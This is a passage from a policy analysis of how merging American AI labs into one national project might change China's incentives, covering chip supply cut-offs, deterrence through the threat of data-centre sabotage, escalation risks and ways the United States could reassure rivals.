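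Chips already in American data centres would keep running after a cut-off, and stockpiles would delay its effect on the supply of new chips. But the American lead depends on continued growth. If shortages reduced the United States' supply of new chips by a quarter for a year, while Chinese compute still grew 2.6-fold, American compute would grow 2.2-fold and the American lead would shrink from 7 to 1 to about 5.9 to 1. To cause such shortages, China would have to restrict supplies to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan too, because much of the chip supply chain is there. It would then risk losing the memory and machines that its own chip factories import.

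### The threat to sabotage data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a more dangerous response. They argued that a state close to becoming the only one with superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it used the system to dominate them or lost control of it. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

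China might find it fairly easy to stop a project that uses the seized compute, because AI projects depend on large, fragile data centres. Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical strikes. If every state expects this, none can hope to win by racing ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. To make the situation more stable, they proposed that states tell one another what would lead to escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

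An attacker also has a choice of targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two countries that each try to build up AI while degrading the other's chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workforce. These inputs take different lengths of time to replace, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to stop expanding its AI if it loses power or cooling. The model is qualitative and does not estimate how likely an attack is. Clancy and Naugle began work in January 2026, when many of the risks were still hypothetical. Less than two months later, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf.

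### Whether a merger would trigger an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American "Manhattan Project" for AI as a likely provocation. A merger of labs would be hard to hide because companies would close projects and thousands of employees would change jobs. China cannot easily see how capable an unreleased model is, so it might treat the merger itself as the warning sign.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, offer a useful way to think about this. A rival fears for its survival only to the extent that it believes three things: that AI can give one country decisive superiority, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose Beijing put the chance of the first at 30%, the second at 50% if the first were true, and the third at 40% if both were. Its overall estimate of the danger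 would be

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%

A merger could persuade Beijing that the United States was on track to achieve decisive superiority, and military control of the project could make American intentions look worse. The first figure would stay the same, because a merger would not make such superiority any more possible in principle. If the second figure rose to 80% and the third to 60%, the overall estimate would be about 14%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a merger could more than double the perceived danger.

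A merger might change Chinese views less if Beijing already sees the labs as part of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's lab, as an extension of American power.

#### Unclear red lines

Nuclear deterrence rests partly on events that both sides can recognise, such as a missile launch. AI capabilities improve gradually and mostly in secret, and nobody has agreed which model or training run would justify an attack. China might therefore attack a project that was never going to succeed, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. A merger would be visible, but it is a poor measure of danger because a lab could make a breakthrough without one. If Washington knew that China treated mergers as a red line, it could instead quietly favour one lab through cloud contracts.

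#### Dispersed compute

The five largest American labs used computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An attacker would have to knock out about 11 sites the size of Colossus 1 to disable half of it. If American compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the merged project would recover from that loss in just under nine months. Copies of its models would probably survive elsewhere.

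A single large training run is easier for China to stop than several smaller ones, so a merged project that put its best chips on one campus would be more vulnerable than five separate labs.

#### Escalation

Covert sabotage might delay a project without starting a war, but missile strikes on Tennessee would be an attack on a nuclear power. Patell and Guest warn that a government facing what it considers an existential threat might even risk nuclear war. They also stress that decisive superiority may not be achievable, because the leading state would have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate. If China trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it, it has much less reason to risk nuclear war.

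Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low end. In peacetime, China would more likely respond to a merger with centralisation, spying and cyberattacks than with missile strikes. A merger during a war over Taiwan would be more dangerous, because the United States and China might already be attacking each other's infrastructure.

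A slow handover would add to the danger. If moving the chips took several months, China would have time to see the threat and act before the merged project had gained much from the chips.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to end their independence, a strategy they call restraint. The United States could keep its lead, but rivals would have to believe its promises.

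Promises are hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty for breaking one that seems large today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, either through an election or because power changes what leaders want.

The United States cannot show good faith simply by spending money. An aggressive government would pay too, since avoiding an attack now would let it dominate later. A penalty for breaking its promise works better, provided the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be large enough, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think escrow is more likely to work. The United States would hand over assets, get them back if it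 kept its word and forfeit them if it did not, but the assets might be worth less than what it could gain by dominating.

The United States could also try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them against other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and ordinary scientific research by AI might still produce new weapons. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. They would also need assurance that a safe model would not help build an unsafe successor.

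A more modest measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. Chips could also enforce limits on what models can do, but that technology may take several years to develop. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so they are weak evidence of intentions, but regular talks would help Washington learn whether Beijing believed American promises.

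Consolidation would make some of these measures easier and others less credible:

| Measure | How a merger could help | How a merger could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | China could negotiate with one project that speaks for the leading American lab | Promises would sound hollow if Washington had justified the merger as a way to beat China |
| Model specifications | One document could cover most of the leading American models | Officials could rewrite it without persuading several companies |
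| Limits built into chips | One large buyer could demand them in all its new chips | Military secrecy could keep out foreign inspectors |
| Verifying that there are no secret projects | Inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch | A huge project could more easily hide a training run among its other work |
| Escrow | The government would control more compute that it could pledge | A project close to dominance would have less to fear from losing it |

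A merged project would probably do more harm than good if it were secret and under military control. The main advantage of a merger is that rivals would have fewer organisations to check, which would not help if they could not inspect the project. Separate companies also place some limits on a president, because several boards and workforces would have to cooperate in an attempt at domination.

But restraint does not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, the merger raised Beijing's estimate of the danger from 6% to about 14%. If inspections and public commitments then convinced Beijing that the United States had a 25% chance of using its superiority in this way, rather than 60%, its estimate of the danger would return to 6%.

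Patell and Guest add that reassurance may only need to last until a rival expects to catch up or gain some other advantage. A merger with a fixed end date might therefore alarm China less than a permanent one, especially if the law required the government to return the chips. Beijing would still have to consider whether Congress would extend the deadline once the project was ahead.
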